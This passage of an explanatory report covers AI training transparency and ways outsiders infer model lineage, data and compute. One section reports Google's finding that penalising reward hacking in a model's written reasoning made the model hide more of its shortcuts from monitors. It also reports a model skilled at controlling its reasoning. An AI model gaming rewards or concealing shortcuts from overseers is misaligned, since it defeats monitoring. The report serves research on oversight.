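Confidential disclosure is meant to avoid this conflict. The developer gives the detailed record to a regulator or auditor, who must keep it secret, and the public gets a summary or a finding. An auditor could compare a model's training data with a well-known test and publish only the percentage of the test's questions that appear in the data. Customers could then judge how far to trust the model's score without competitors learning anything about the sources. An auditor could also use a company's training logs to confirm that it had not started from a rival's weights, and keep the logs private. Hattingh is generally critical of xAI's case but accepts that disclosure to regulators could plausibly meet some of the public's need.

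The best-known version of the idea is called "trust but verify", a phrase that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied to AI policy. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) develop it in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the government trusts them to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check what the companies say. Singer and colleagues argue that this helps policymakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure and checking produce evidence for better rules later.

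Their report is mainly about SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models. That law covers how companies manage severe risks and exempts trade secrets, so applying "trust but verify" to training histories would take new legislation or a broad reading of existing law. A proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closer to covering those histories. According to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), it would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models and would give the federal government a closer look at the process. If companies had to name the models that write their training data or grade their new models' answers, the government would learn a good deal about lineage by distillation.

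Another argument for confidential disclosure is that different people need different information. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) draw on long experience of corporate reporting on subjects such as climate change. They note that investors want to know about a company's financial risks, governments need to make and enforce policy, civil society groups look for effects on people, and AI researchers want information that helps with safety and security. A single report won't satisfy all of them. Allison-Hope and Wallace don't argue for secrecy, but their reasoning supports giving each audience its own level of detail. A patient using a medical chatbot has little use for a learning-rate schedule, but an inspector checking whether the developer's account is true might need it.

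Supporters of publication reply that outside researchers would still lack the data they need for comparisons unless the arrangement gave them access too. They add that a small group of inspectors would be less likely than a large research community to notice a problem nobody had thought to look for, which is Hattingh's point about the toxic ingredient. The public would also have to trust the inspectors, and people with enough expertise to read a training record often come from the industry or later join it. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its authors has since moved to Anthropic, another to a California state agency, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves are not evidence that its conclusions are biased, but a regulator that recruits from such a small pool would need rules about conflicts of interest from the start.

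### Infer what developers don't disclose

The remaining proposal doesn't depend on developers' cooperation. Yax and colleagues observe that most new models inherit weights or training data from existing ones. Developers upload a few hundred new language models to Hugging Face every day, and few explain how they trained them. A law aimed at the largest companies would not affect most of these models.

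Yax and colleagues based their method, PhyloLM, on one from population genetics. Geneticists estimate how closely two populations are related by comparing how common certain gene variants are in each. PhyloLM similarly compares how often models produce particular words when continuing the same short passages. Yax and colleagues present it as a way to study relationships between models "even in the absence of transparent training information", including proprietary models from companies that disclose little. They estimate that it needs about a tenth as many tokens per model as MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

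Unlike every kind of disclosure, inference doesn't rely on the developer's honesty. With a reliable method of comparing outputs or weights, a researcher could test the unverified claims about a model's origins in the transparency index. Outsiders can also apply these methods to old models whose developers have lost interest or gone out of business, if the models are still available.

Yax and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has limits. Chat services are a problem because they add text to prompts. Methods from genetics also assume that common ancestors are extinct, but Mistral 7B can be compared alongside models built from it, and the tree will then wrongly place it at the end of a branch instead of at a fork. They say that their trees show how models evolved "or at least their training similarity". That qualification matters because models with similar outputs need not share any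 weights.

Even a perfect method of this kind would recover only part of a training history. PhyloLM placed some of OpenAI's GPT-3 models near others trained on Common Crawl, and Yax and colleagues concluded that the GPT-3 models may have trained on a version of it too. OpenAI's 2020 paper confirms this, but it also gives proportions and quantities of training data that PhyloLM could not supply. If an outsider finds that one undocumented model descends from another, both remain largely unexplained.

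This may be enough for people who want to know about lineage specifically. Reliable inference would also weaken developers' case for keeping lineage secret, since a fact that any competitor can easily work out has little value as a trade secret. It would not affect their case for protecting filtering rules or reward designs, which outsiders can't infer from lineage.

### Questions of fact on which the views differ

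Evidence can't settle all of this disagreement. Someone who believes that citizens are entitled to know how influential systems work won't change their mind if the records turn out to be dull, and someone who regards a dataset as private property may not care how useful it would be to others. But much of the disagreement depends on facts. Even Wan and colleagues, who favour publication, treat it as an open question when transparency really conflicts with other values and what its drawbacks are.

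**How much understanding do outsiders lose without the records?** Researchers could study this by taking two fully documented models and trying to explain a difference between them, first without the training records and then with them. If the explanations made without the records usually held up, the scientific case for publishing the records would be weaker, and developers would have better grounds for saying that secrecy does little harm. If those explanations were often wrong, it would be hard to dismiss the public's interest as mere curiosity. The result might also differ by type of record. If outsiders need the data mixture but not the learning rates, for example, a much shorter disclosure would provide most of the benefit.

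**How reliable is inference from outside?** A good test would use models whose lineage is known but hidden from the investigators, including some whose makers had tried to disguise it. The false alarm rate would matter as much as the detection rate, because a wrong accusation of copying can damage a company. High accuracy on such a test would give legislators a reason to concentrate on what inference can't recover, such as data sources. If the methods failed whenever a developer took simple precautions, or whenever investigators could see only the text a model produces, people who now rely on inference would need the developers' help.

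**Does lineage predict anything that people care about?** A hospital that uses one model to check another's work wants to know whether both will make the same mistakes. If related models share errors much more often than unrelated models of similar ability, buyers and regulators have a practical reason to ask about lineage, and developers will find it harder to justify not disclosing it. If ability or shared public data explains most of the shared errors, lineage matters mainly in disputes over ownership and licences, and a regulator concerned with safety would do better to test for them directly.

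**Do disclosure laws produce useful information?** Orr calls the early summaries under the new laws broad and vague. Supporters of publication can reply that enforcement has only just begun. Their case would be stronger if later summaries named sources and quantities, and if buyers or researchers could show that this information had changed their decisions. If the summaries stayed vague even after regulators had imposed penalties, confidential access would look like the better way to get details. Developers have so far mostly predicted harm. A documented case of a competitor using a required summary to copy a valuable method would greatly strengthen their argument, while several years of disclosure without such a case would count against it.

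**Can anyone check a confidential account?** A regulator who receives a training record and cannot test it knows only what the developer chose to write. Confidential disclosure would then add little beyond the threat of punishment for lying, whereas former employees, rivals and researchers could contradict a false statement in a published record. If inspectors can detect a false or incomplete record at reasonable cost, without taking the developer's secrets with them, both sides would have reason to change their positions. Supporters of publication could accept more secrecy about the details, and developers could no longer argue that accountability requires them to give their methods to competitors.

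## How much of the difference between two models can be explained without their histories

Anyone who can run two models on the same test can describe how they differ. It is harder to explain what the developers did to produce the difference, because very different training decisions can lead to the same score.

### A ten-point gap

An outsider can estimate whether luck explains a gap between two models' test scores from the scores and the number of questions. Suppose model A answers 60% of the questions on a mathematics test correctly and model B answers 70%. If the test has 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap (its typical random variation) is about 2 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If it has only 100 questions, the standard error is nearly 7 points, and the gap may be due to luck.

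If the gap is real, B's developer may have used better data, more compute or a better training method, or may have distilled B from a stronger model. B may also have met the test questions, or something close to them, during training. An outsider can investigate each possibility to some extent:

| Possible cause | What an outsider can try | What only the history can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the test | Write new questions of the same kind and see whether B's lead shrinks | Whether B's data contained the old questions or practice material modelled on them |
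| Training method | Hold both models to short answers and see whether B's lead depends on long reasoning | Which stage taught B to reason at length, and with what rewards |
| Compute | Estimate it from published figures, if there are any | The actual amount |
| Data | Fine-tune both models on the same material and test them again, if the weights are available | Which sources or filters helped B |
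| Distillation | Look for another model's phrasing and mistakes in B's answers | Whether B learned them from that model or from web pages that quote it |

New questions are probably the most useful of these. If A still scores 60%, the new questions are about as hard as the old ones. If B then drops from 70% to 62%, roughly eight points of its ten-point lead depended on something specific to the old test. If B stays at 70%, the outsider can rule out memorised answers, but data, compute, method and distillation could still explain the lead, alone or in combination.

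The effects of combined changes are hard to separate even with the training records. If B's developer changed both the data and the method, the new data alone might have raised the score from 60 to 63, and the new method alone from 60 to 64, while the two together raised it to 70. Three of the ten points would then come only from combining the changes. The record of B's final training run would show both changes, but not the scores of 63 and 64, which come from trial runs in which the developer changed one thing at a time. A training history that leaves out those runs may therefore list the causes of a difference without showing how much each contributed.

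### Overlap between the test and the training data

A developer can check its own training data for test questions. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on training AI agents, compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of tests. The researchers searched for identical stretches of text, then for near-duplicates, and then for tasks that meant the same thing in different words. Outsiders can often get the test items, but they can't make this comparison without the training tasks. They can't rely on developers to report the result either, since Wan and colleagues found that no company in the 2025 index did so adequately.

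Searching the training data doesn't reveal every way a test can influence training. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures whether AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, reviews several. A search for matching text misses paraphrased questions. Training and test examples may come from the same source, so that a model learns the source's peculiarities along with the subject. A developer can also run the same test repeatedly and keep whichever changes raise the score. The training data may then contain no trace of the test, and the evidence would be in the developer's log of experiments.

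Developers can also prepare a model for a type of test without using any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this practice, which they don't regard as cheating, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, a developer might include many multiple-choice questions in the training data because popular tests use them. The model then scores better than an equally knowledgeable model that has rarely seen the format.

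To correct for this, they fine-tuned dozens of open models on the same task-related data before testing them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without this fine-tuning, newer models clearly outscored older ones trained with the same amount of compute. With it, the advantage largely disappeared, and model families that had seemed far apart scored much closer together. Much of the apparent progress at a given level of compute had come from preparation for the tests.

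This method partly makes up for a missing history, because an outsider can give A as much practice as B without knowing how much B had. If A and B score equally well after identical fine-tuning, B probably owed its lead to practice. But the outsider must be able to fine-tune both models, which rules out many closed ones. Comparing models at equal compute also requires knowing how much compute each one used.

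### Experiments on models with documented histories

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by training the models themselves. EleutherAI built the Pythia models for this purpose. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the same data in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each. If two of these models behave differently, the reason is almost certainly their size. The researchers also repeated the last part of training for several models, changing only masculine pronouns to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender stereotyping, and the change in pronouns must have been the cause.

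The Allen Institute's OLMo releases allow similar work on newer training recipes, and checkpoints can reveal things that a finished model can't. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model could retrieve facts in different kinds of exercise. It could complete sentences by step 70,000 of training, answer open questions by step 85,000 and handle multiple choice by step 99,000. It couldn't handle a negated form of multiple choice until step 868,000, and it could judge whether a statement was true only at the long-context checkpoint, in the third stage of pretraining. Someone who compared two models using true-or-false questions might therefore conclude that one had stored fewer facts, when its training had only stopped before it could handle that kind of question.

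Patel and Han (2026) made the most direct attempt to separate the contributions of model recipes and data to progress, in a small experiment reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the architecture and training settings) and a public dataset. They trained models on combinations of the two, including pairings that no developer had used at the time, such as an old recipe with new data. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets range from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended to much larger collections filtered using a program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

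Patel and Han scored each model on ten fairly easy tests and expressed the gains as reductions in compute. With the 2025 data, a model needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score as with the 2019 data. The newer recipes cut the compute by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement hardly interacted, and adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. In this experiment, someone who knew only a model's dataset and recipe could predict its score fairly well.

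It's unclear how far this applies to the largest models. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model, about one thirty-thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with good. They also point out that better recipes may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure. And they studied only pretraining, using public methods. Their result is good evidence that data can matter more than architecture, but we can't use it to work out how much of the gap between two closed models comes from each.

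### Recovering the data and compute from outside

When a developer hasn't documented its training data, an outsider can try to find out whether it included a particular text. The usual methods, called membership inference, rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on. But a model also assigns high probabilities to any text that is easy to predict, such as a standard software licence. More refined methods compare these probabilities with a second model's, or look only at the words in the passage to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

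In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods on the Pythia models. They could check the answers because EleutherAI had published the training data. In most settings the methods barely did better than guessing. A given passage usually appears only once or a few times among hundreds of billions of training tokens, so it leaves little trace in the model. Many passages outside the training data also share phrases with passages inside it. Some earlier results had looked better partly because the "unseen" texts were more recent than the "seen" ones, so a method could succeed by picking up on dates.

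These methods work better on text that appears many times in the training data. A model that can recite a long and unusual passage word for word almost certainly trained on a copy, but failure to recite it is very weak evidence that the model didn't.

Outsiders can learn more from a large collection of texts than from one passage. In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that each of 1,018 models assigned to each of 10,000 text fragments from the Pile. They report that comparing these probabilities with the models' test scores can expose leaked data, because a model that predicts the fragments much better than its scores suggest may have trained on them. They also identified which of 17 kinds of text each model predicted best relative to the other models. This gives a rough idea of what the developer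 emphasised, such as code or medical abstracts, but not how much of it they used. Both methods require token probabilities, which many chat services don't provide.

A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can reveal some of the proportions of different kinds of text in the sample used to build it. Developers often publish the tokenizer even when the model is closed. They usually build it by starting with single bytes or characters and repeatedly joining the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text. The order of the joins therefore shows which pairs were most common.

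Say one pair of characters appears 9 times per thousand in code and once per thousand in English, and another appears 2 times in code and 5 times in English. If the tokenizer joined the first pair before the second, the first must have been at least as common in the sample. With *a* as the share of code and the rest English,

9*a* + 1(1 − *a*) ≥ 2*a* + 5(1 − *a*),

so *a* is at least 4/11, or about 36%. Thousands of joins give thousands of such limits, which together narrow the possible mixture considerably. With this method Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, estimated that about 60% of the text behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's was in languages other than English.

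These are estimates of the sample used to build the tokenizer. The developer may have trained the model on a different mixture of data, and may reuse the tokenizer for several generations of models. The method also provides no information about fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

For compute, a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. OpenAI's published figures for GPT-3's weights and tokens give

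6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

If the developer hasn't published those two numbers, an outsider can estimate compute from the hardware. Meta reported 7.38 million chip-hours for Llama 4, on chips that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips run well below their top speed in practice, and if Meta's ran at between a fifth and a half of it, the total was between 5 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. An estimate this rough can show whether one model took ten times as much compute as another, but not whether it took 50% more.

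Some developers publish neither set of figures. Outsiders may then estimate a model's compute from its test scores, but using that estimate to explain the same scores would be circular.

### Google's account of unmentioned shortcuts

In October 2026 Google disclosed a result about reward hacking from its own training that no outsider could have obtained. Reward hacking is when a model gets its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch such behaviour.

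Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that also applied its pressure against shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

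If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have seen fewer references to cheating and concluded that the training was working.

An outsider with both the reasoning and the solutions could have noticed the mismatch, but not its cause. Google could investigate the cause because it had a comparable run. When the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although it comes from a single comparison that outsiders can't repeat.

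The run was not part of any model that Google released, so it doesn't explain how Argon behaves. It is more useful as a reason to ask other developers whether their training process had access to the model's reasoning. Outsiders need that answer to interpret why one company's model mentions its shortcuts less often than another's. The model may take fewer shortcuts, or its developer may have trained it on what its reasoning looks like.

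### OpenAI's pretraining losses

In November 2026 OpenAI published a pretraining measurement for 13 of its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

The measurement is called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

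loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 1.54, and a lower loss is better. OpenAI measured all its models on the same body of its own code, which it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. The typical probability given to the correct next token (the geometric mean) therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

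Because OpenAI measured the models before reinforcement learning, outsiders can now separate the effects of pretraining from those of the later stages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Better pretraining therefore can't explain much of the gap, and Lorica attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) applies the same reasoning to GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The loss barely changed, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period must have come after pretraining. Outsiders could not have drawn these conclusions from test scores alone. They needed the losses, which OpenAI published without revealing its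 data sources or methods.

The figures also show that the loss suddenly began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

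It is much less clear why the loss began to fall faster. One possibility is that AI systems have started to speed up AI research. gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) prefers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing capacity. Both explanations fit the published losses. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help explain the faster fall. If the new models' losses were roughly what earlier trends predict for their compute, OpenAI had mainly used more compute. If they were lower, the data or the methods had improved.

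The data could also affect the measurement itself. A developer that puts more code into its training mixture will probably get a lower loss on code, even if the model improves at nothing else. Patel and Han avoided comparing losses in their experiment because their models had trained on different data. Don't Worry About the Vase adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which alters what counts as one prediction, and that OpenAI used a small body of code for the measurement. Techkoll reports that two broad indexes of capability show no matching acceleration in 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which affects test results but not pretraining loss.

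Anthropic published its own losses on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. But the two companies used different texts, so the figures don't show which has the better pretrained models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the difficulty of comparing laboratories among the problems that Pachocki concedes. The disclosures help to explain differences between models from the same company but not, so far, between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic one. For that, both companies would have to run their models on the same unseen text and report loss per byte instead of per token, so that differences between tokenizers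 didn't affect the comparison.

Without such figures, outsiders have to argue from test scores. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress on a capability index roughly doubled in 2024, around the time of its first reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Others have attributed Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help its researchers, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have taken the same step OpenAI took earlier, large-scale reinforcement learning. The scores show when each change happened and how large it was, but they fit either explanation. Anthropic could probably settle much of the argument by publishing how much compute it used on reinforcement learning for each model.

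### Whether behavioural testing is enough

Many people who use AI models don't need to know why one does better than another. Behavioural testing is enough for them when the job is well defined and the test material is new to the models. An insurance company that wants a model to sort claims can run two candidates on several hundred of its own past claims and choose the one that makes fewer mistakes. The claims are private, so neither model is likely to have trained on them. A full training history would be a poor substitute for this test.

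Testing alone is less adequate when nobody knows what to test for. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make the reasoning a less reliable guide for people who monitor the model. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the test for it did not exist yet. A training record might not have revealed it either, but a record showing that training had put pressure on a model's reasoning would give testers a reason to look there first.

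Tests also become less informative as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities METR tracks are getting harder to measure. Two models that answer nearly every question on a test correctly will get nearly the same score, no matter how much they differ on harder work.

Behavioural tests are least informative about models that don't exist yet. A regulator may want to know whether a developer's next model will also conceal its shortcuts, and the developer may want to prevent it. Testing the current model can reveal the problem, but the remedy depends on the cause. In Google's case, the comparison between training runs pointed to a remedy, which was to exclude the model's reasoning from the information used to reward it.

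## Testing for common descent from model weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative keeps much of its parent's structure in the same places. Two models that started from separate random weights don't match in this way, even if they trained on the same text. Anyone who can download both models can check for a match, and Zhu and colleagues turned this check into a formal test.

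### Why shuffled copies give an exact p-value

The test described earlier, which compares the second model with shuffled copies of the first, gives an exact p-value. If the models are independent, a value of 0.01 or lower comes up one time in a hundred.

The proof requires that the first model's random starting weights be equally likely in any order of the hidden units, and that training treat the units alike. Both conditions normally hold. A developer would break the second by, for example, giving each unit a learning rate that depended on its position in the layer.

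The proof needs no assumptions about the second model, so a developer who suspects a rival of copying can run the test without trusting anything the rival says. Tampering with a copy might cause the test to miss it, but would not make the test more likely to wrongly flag an independent model.

The difficulty is that small p-values take a lot of computation. With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 0.01, which is too weak for screening many pairs of models. A p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles.

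### Matching the hidden units

Zhu and colleagues avoid the shuffling by choosing a measure of resemblance whose behaviour for independent models they can calculate in advance. Each hidden unit has a row of incoming weights. The test compares every row in a layer of model A with every row in the same layer of model B, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Here is an invented example with four hidden units:

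| | B's unit 1 | B's unit 2 | B's unit 3 | B's unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's unit 1 | 0.94 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| A's unit 2 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| A's unit 3 | −0.08 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| A's unit 4 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.93 |

A standard algorithm then pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. In this case it pairs 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and so on, so A's units have the partners 1, 2, 3, 4. The last step measures how well the partners' order agrees with the original numbering, using Spearman's rank correlation:

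r = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of units and *d* is the difference between a unit's number and its partner's. All the differences in the example are zero, so r = 1.

If the models were independent, all 24 possible orders of four partners would be equally likely. Only one of them gives r = 1, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. Suppose instead that the partners in the best pairing had been 3, 1, 4, 2. The differences would be 2, 1, 1 and 2, their squares would sum to 10, and r would be 0. Thirteen of the 24 orders give an r of 0 or higher, so the p-value would be 0.54.

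Four units are too few to provide strong evidence, but a real model has far more. Each of the 32 blocks of Llama 2-7B contains a layer with 11,008 hidden units. For independent models, the correlation in such a layer would typically fall within about 0.01 of zero, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be overwhelming evidence of a connection. The test can therefore reveal common descent even when most of the units are paired incorrectly.

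Zhu and colleagues then combine the 32 p-values by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. For instance, two blocks with p-values of 0.05 each give a combined p-value of 0.017. They also ran a version of the test that compares how strongly the units respond to random text instead of comparing their incoming weights.

### Results on public models

Of the 210 pairs among the 21 models in the study, 69 were related, including siblings fine-tuned separately from the same parent. The matching test gave all 69 a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that a computer's usual format can hold. The p-values of the other 141 pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for independent models. These are some of the results for Llama 2-7B:

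| Compared with Llama 2-7B | Related? | p-value from 99 shuffles | p-value from matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original LLaMA-7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama-7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma-7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma, a model for mathematics, is the hardest case. It was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's training, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on, and its connection to Llama 2 was still unmistakable.

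The shuffle tests in the third column measured the plain distance between the two models' weights. Earlier researchers had rejected that distance as a sign of descent because some related models are further apart than unrelated ones. It works here because each distance is compared only with the distances for shuffled copies of the same model, which probably puts all the pairs on a common scale. Comparing the models' next-token probabilities did not work, since by that measure CodeLlama was further from its ancestor, Llama 2, than the unrelated Amber was.

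The method also settled whether Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from Mistral, was related to Llama 2-70B. The p-value for the pair was again below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Llama 3.1-70B, which Meta trained from scratch, had a p-value of 0.571 against Llama 2-70B, so a shared developer and a similar design were not enough to produce a low p-value. The test shows only that Miqu and Llama 2 are related, but Miqu must be the descendant because Meta had published Llama 2 first.

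To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four tests on the pair at each of four points in training. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05 (0.027), about what chance would produce. Shared data and methods therefore don't seem to make independent models look related, at least over the 18 billion tokens of this experiment.

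### A second test with fewer assumptions

The matching test fails if someone has renumbered the copy's hidden units, and it requires both models to have the same architecture. Zhu and colleagues' second test has neither limitation.

In most current language models, each hidden unit in the layers concerned has two rows of incoming weights, called the gate row and the up row, and the model multiplies their results together. Anyone who renumbers the gate rows must renumber the up rows in the same way, or the model's answers will change. The second test therefore matches the units of the two models twice, once by the gate results and once by the up results, and checks whether the two matchings agree.

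Suppose B is a copy of A with its four units renumbered, so that the partners of A's units 1, 2, 3 and 4 are B's units 3, 1, 4 and 2. The first test gives a correlation of 0, as calculated above. In the second test, both matchings produce 3, 1, 4, 2, so the correlation between them is 1.

This test lacks the exact guarantee because nobody has proved that the two matchings must be unrelated when the models are independent. A unit's gate and up rows could have something in common that influences both. In practice, the results look like valid p-values, spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs and at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for all 69 related ones. Zhu and colleagues also replaced each of Vicuna's 32 layers in turn with a new one, twice as wide and trained from scratch to imitate the old one. The test still matched every new layer to the original in Llama 2, with a p-value of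 about 10⁻²⁶ in the weakest case.

The second test can compare layers of different sizes, so it can also trace parts of a model to their source. Meta had said that it pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make the starting weights of Llama 3.2-3B. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the larger model's 32 blocks with each of the smaller one's 28, and found the origin of all 28. With 896 comparisons and a threshold of one in 10,000, about 0.09 false matches would be expected by chance. Meta had left out blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29, which are six apart. It had also cut the hidden units in each block from 14,336 to 8,192, and the units it kept in the first block came from across the whole range.

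The results were less complete for the even smaller Llama 3.2-1B, in which blocks 12, 13 and 14 had no match below the threshold but the other 13 blocks did. An unmatched block is therefore weak evidence that the developer trained that block from scratch.

### Fingerprints and a public tool

Older, simpler weight-based fingerprints are good enough for most models. HuRef (2024) relies on the fact that fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a model's weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses the spread of the weights in the attention layers, which control how a model relates each token to earlier ones. Its method became known for a correlation of 0.927 between models from Huawei and Alibaba, which led to a public dispute.

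Such a number has to be compared with the scores of unrelated models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports correlations of about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Comparing weights directly separates related from unrelated models much more clearly. The paper reports a cosine similarity of 0.998 between Mistral 7B and a heavily quantized copy, and 0.003 between that copy and an unrelated model of the same shape. However, someone who deliberately disguises a model's origin can defeat the simpler tests.

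Researchers can also find out what unrelated models score by creating many of them. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) does this for SeedPrints, a test that looks for biases left over from a model's random starting weights. The paper compares about 2,500 pairs of untrained models on 10,000 random inputs, and the correlations form a bell curve centred on zero. Untrained models are easy to make in such numbers, but they have no training data in common, so this check is less demanding than the one with the two OLMo models.

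Earlier research found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Bin Adil and Aamir built a free tool for checking such models that combines four kinds of fingerprint. To keep the checks practical, the tool reads only a sample of each model's weights, always from the same positions. For a seven-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, and a scan takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. The tool compares the sample with 37 well-known base models and reports a match only if the estimated probability is 0.9 or higher.

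The tool identified the right parent in all 13 scored cases in a test on models whose developers had documented their origins, including Zephyr and OpenHermes from the Mistral family. It raised no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs, the highest of which scored 0.66. These results are good, but the test was small. With zero errors in 107 pairs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%, which would lead to many mistaken accusations on a site with nearly three million models.

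The tool also made some mistakes. It reported no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, because it can't yet compare models of different depths. It correctly identified the parent of one lightly fine-tuned model but labelled the model a quantized copy, because the fine-tuning had barely changed the weights.

### Recovering the recipe of a merged model

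Sampling the same positions in every model also makes it possible to estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Most ways of merging models take a weighted average of the parents' weights, or something close to it. If a weight is 2 in one parent, 7 in the other and 4 in the merged model, the mix was 60% the first parent and 40% the second. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the proportions, adding up to 100%, that best fit about half a million such weights at once.

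They tried this on NeuralPipe, the merged model described earlier. The estimated proportions for each layer had a correlation of 0.999 with the published recipe in the attention layers and 0.970 in the others. Among the others, the largest error was in the first layer, where the parents are nearly identical and no method could determine how much came from each.

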